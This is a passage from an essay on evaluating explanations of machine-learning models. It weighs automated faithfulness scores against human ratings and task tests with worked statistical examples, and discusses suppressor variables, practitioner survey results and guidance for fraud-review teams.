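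People can also choose the kind of explanation and leave the search to an algorithm. Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, propose asking users what would count as a reason in their field, then designing a method that provides such reasons or showing that none can. For instance, a chemist who wants to know which part of a molecule led a neural network to classify it as toxic could describe the relevant kinds of structure in a chemical query language. The user's specification replaces a general assumption such as "shorter is better". Naik and Turán don't expect this approach to work everywhere, and they acknowledge that getting a specification from users may be difficult.

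New kinds of explanation need human judgement because nobody has validated a score for them. Schuff and colleagues accept a "grace period" when researchers can only assume their scores are reasonable, until there are enough systems to test. They also argue that people may notice strengths in an unconventional explanation that existing scores miss.

### Comparing a score with ratings for 20 candidates

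Suppose a researcher has 20 candidate explanations whose scores, ratings and usefulness for a task are jointly normal. If the scores have a correlation of 0.3 with usefulness, choosing the highest-scoring explanation gives an expected usefulness about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, by the best-of-N formula.

Ratings from people are noisy. A single-rater reliability of 0.2 means that only a fifth of the variation in one person's ratings reflects differences between explanations on which people agree. Averaging five ratings raises the reliability to

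5 × 0.2 / (1 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.56

The average rating's correlation with the true rating (the one an unlimited number of people would give) is the square root of this, 0.745. If true ratings correlate perfectly with usefulness, choosing the highest-rated candidate gains 0.745 × 1.87 = 1.39 standard deviations. But if the correlation is only 0.3, the gain is 0.3 × 1.39 = 0.42, less than the gain from using the score alone.

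| Ratings per candidate | Ratings in total | Gain if true ratings track usefulness | Gain if they correlate with it at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 100 | 1.39 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 400 | 1.70 | 0.51 |
| Unlimited | – | 1.87 | 0.56 |

Adding raters reduces noise, but it can't correct a preference for unhelpful explanations. With five ratings per candidate, people beat the score only if true ratings correlate with usefulness at more than 0.3/0.745 = 0.40.

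Neither correlation of 0.3 is a direct estimate. Schuff and colleagues cite two studies of written explanations in which the best score had correlations of 0.29 and 0.39 with ratings, rather than with usefulness. The nearest evidence on how ratings relate to usefulness comes from Baer and colleagues, who found that participants' self-ratings correlated with their prediction accuracy only when explanations were fully correct. This finding compares people rather than explanations, but it suggests that the gain of 1.39 is optimistic.

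Assuming normality probably favours the score. If 1% of candidates score highly only because of a flaw in the score, the gain from optimising it falls from 0.56 to 0.09, as calculated earlier. People would probably notice if an explanation was empty, but not if it failed to mention postcode.

The calculation also treats disagreement between raters as noise, although it may reflect different needs. Suppose all the disagreement reflects different needs, and every reader knows what helps them. A reader who picks their own favourite from the 20 then gains 1.87. A reader who has to accept the favourite of five other people gains only 0.62, because the panel's average has a correlation of 0.33 with what that reader needs. Low agreement is therefore a reason to recruit more raters if it comes from carelessness, but to let readers choose for themselves if it comes from real differences. Asking the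 same people to rate the same explanations twice would help distinguish the two.

Measuring performance avoids the assumption that ratings track usefulness, but it takes more work. Suppose readers get 70% of questions right on average, and the candidates' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If one person answers 20 questions with an explanation, the result has a reliability of about 0.19, even if everyone is equally able. Using five people per candidate would give nearly the same gain as in the first calculation, about 1.38 standard deviations or 7 percentage points, but would require 2,000 answers instead of 100 ratings.

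Whether testing is worth the cost depends on the stakes. Choosing by the score would raise accuracy by about 3 points, and testing would add about 4 more. If the test costs £4,000, it pays for itself after about 10,000 decisions when each wrong decision costs £10, and after about 100 when each costs £1,000. High stakes justify testing how well people perform, but they don't by themselves justify choosing the explanation people like best.

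### Combining a score with human choice

If people choose only among explanations that pass a faithfulness threshold, appeal can't make up for inaccuracy, as it could in a weighted average of faithfulness and appeal. For example, limiting the squared distance from the full list to 1.2 leaves four of the eight subsets of the lender's weights: income alone, income with savings, income with postcode, and all three. The applicant can choose the shortest, and the auditor can choose one that includes postcode. With a stricter limit of 0.5, the only remaining subset that includes postcode would be the full list.

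The experiment by Baer and colleagues supports using a threshold but doesn't establish its exact value, since the comparison between 85% and 100% correct highlighting was inconclusive. The unreliable self-ratings are another reason to remove unfaithful explanations before asking people what they think. With real models, however, researchers have to estimate correctness from a computed score, so a threshold will exclude some good explanations and include some bad ones.

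Shortlisting candidates by score helps most when there are too many for people to read. The table compares procedures for 1,000 candidates under the same assumptions as before, plus the assumption that errors in the score are unrelated to errors in the ratings.

| Procedure | Ratings in total | Gain if true ratings track usefulness | Gain if they correlate with it at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score picks one | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
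| People rate 20 random candidates | 100 | 1.39 | 0.42 |
| The score picks 20 and people rate them | 100 | 2.03 | 1.11 |

The combination does best in both columns and also gives some protection against extreme candidates. If 1% of the 1,000 candidates have the flaw described earlier, they fill about half of the shortlist. People whose ratings track usefulness would reject them and still gain about 1.9, whereas selecting by score alone would pick one of them, with a quality of −2.

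A shortlist can still exclude the explanation a particular reader needs. For example, a general faithfulness score would exclude "postcode: 0.4". Reserving a few places for random candidates would give unusual explanations a chance of being shown. It would also show the researcher how people rate low-scoring explanations.

Schuff and colleagues recommend retesting scores periodically and watching for changes in who the users are or in how their ratings relate to one another. A new model or search method would be an equally good reason to retest. But small tests will miss a gradual decline. A researcher would need about 134 explanations in each of the two tests to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correlation from 0.5 to 0.2. It may be more practical to check whether people do better with the optimised explanation than with a plain default, since that is the purpose of the optimisation.

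Schuff and colleagues also suggest ranking systems by Pareto fronts, which avoids combining several measures into one. When they did this with six human measures, 8 of their 15 systems shared first place, including an artificial one that gave random answers with correct supporting sentences. With so many measures, almost any system will beat each rival on at least one. They recommend adding measures only when there are enough systems to compare, but a minimum standard for essential qualities, such as correct answers, would address the problem more directly.

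### Whether human judgement is the right standard

Moshkovitz and colleagues want studies with people to measure whether explanations improve performance on a specific task, not whether users find them plausible or satisfying. Buçinca and colleagues found that results reversed between a simplified task and real decisions, which supports an even stricter view that only tests on real tasks count. This view is largely right for claims that an explanation is useful.

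Requiring every explanation to improve people's performance on a real task is too strict for some claims. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the evaluation should match the claim, so a researcher who claims only to have found a shorter decision tree needs only a formula. Performance on a real task also doesn't establish faithfulness, because people can make better decisions with highlighting that is unrelated to the model's reasoning. Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves accept automated scores that researchers have validated for a task as a cheaper complement to studies with people, and they recognise that understanding a model may be a goal in itself.

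Others doubt that people's expectations can be a standard at all. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, base their objection on suppressor variables, which are features that don't predict the outcome themselves but help a model remove noise from features that do. In their example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Age still helps the model because normal blood pressure rises with age.

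Suppose a model subtracts the normal blood pressure for a patient's age from the measured pressure. A 40-year-old with a reading of 140 and a norm of 120 gets a result of 20, as does a 70-year-old with a reading of 160 and a norm of 140. The model needs age to make this correction, and many attribution methods will give age a large score. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease might then reject a sound model. Haufe and colleagues show that Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations can all assign importance to variables like age, which are called suppressors.

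Haufe and colleagues conclude that researchers should formally define what each explanation is meant to establish, and test methods on artificial data with known answers. This is a strong argument against judging an explanation by whether it matches an expert's expectations. But people still have to choose what to define. Someone who wants to know how the model responds to age needs an explanation that gives age a score other than zero, while someone looking for signs of the disease needs one that gives it zero. Haufe and colleagues accept that correctness depends on the use, so people have to choose the question before they can use a formula to check the answer. Only a study with people can then establish whether readers understand the explanation.

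The same argument applies to the auditor. A large number for postcode could mean that the lender's model penalises an area, or that it uses postcode to correct another feature, such as adjusting income for local living costs. An auditor who wants to ban every use of postcode needs to see the number in either case, but one looking for discrimination also needs to know what the model uses postcode for.

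A third position is that nobody should trade faithfulness for appeal. In *Interpretability evaluation*, Ward advises checking separately whether an explanation satisfies its users and whether it is faithful to the model. Ward considers reliable faithfulness especially important in safety-related systems, but also lists ease of understanding and faithfulness among the qualities developers may have to trade off. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly say that a summary may give up some fidelity to be more usable, depending on the task.

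Much of this conflict disappears if an explanation omits features instead of changing their weights. "Income: 3.0" is incomplete but true, and the lender can add that two smaller factors also contributed. The L1 penalty's version, "income: 2.5, savings: 0.5", includes more features but gives the wrong weight for both. A lender has a reason to use a simplified explanation if people perform better with it, provided the lender discloses the omission. Merely liking it better is not a comparable benefit to weigh against a loss of accuracy.

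### Current practice and guidance

In practice, the alternative to a validated score is often convenience. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used explanations:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| Chose a method because it was popular | 47.1% |
| Chose a method because it had rigorous research behind it | 29.4% |
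| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Used quantitative scores | 35.3% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 44.1% |

Moshkovitz and colleagues think practitioners ignore scores because nobody has proved that they are relevant to real work. This is plausible, but the reported answers don't establish the reason, and a lack of time or suitable software could also explain it. Practitioners most often check explanations against expert knowledge, but suppressor variables make this check unreliable. Scores can also be hard to interpret. One interviewee in *ExCritique* said that "making sense of the score" was the most important issue.

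Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a checklist for research papers. A paper should have a precise definition of its goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a faithfulness test suited to the goal, a concrete use and an evaluation with users in the intended setting. Someone choosing an explanation for an organisation could use the same list, starting with the decision the explanation is supposed to improve.

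*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* gives fraud teams more specific advice, but it is harder to follow. The paper recommends three variants of Shapley values for clarity, including the one that fills in missing features with values from similar cases. It then warns against that variant because it raised confidence without improving accuracy. A team that cares most about correct decisions should give the warning more weight, since clarity is useful mainly if it leads to better decisions.

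Kenny and colleagues recommend including "no explanation" among the candidates, an option normally left out when people score explanations or vote between them. In the fraud study, a typical review took about 16% longer with the variant that replaces missing features with zero than with no explanation, with no clear gain in accuracy. A company that found the same in its own tests could remove the explanation from the analysts' screen and keep it for auditors, who have a different task and more time to read.
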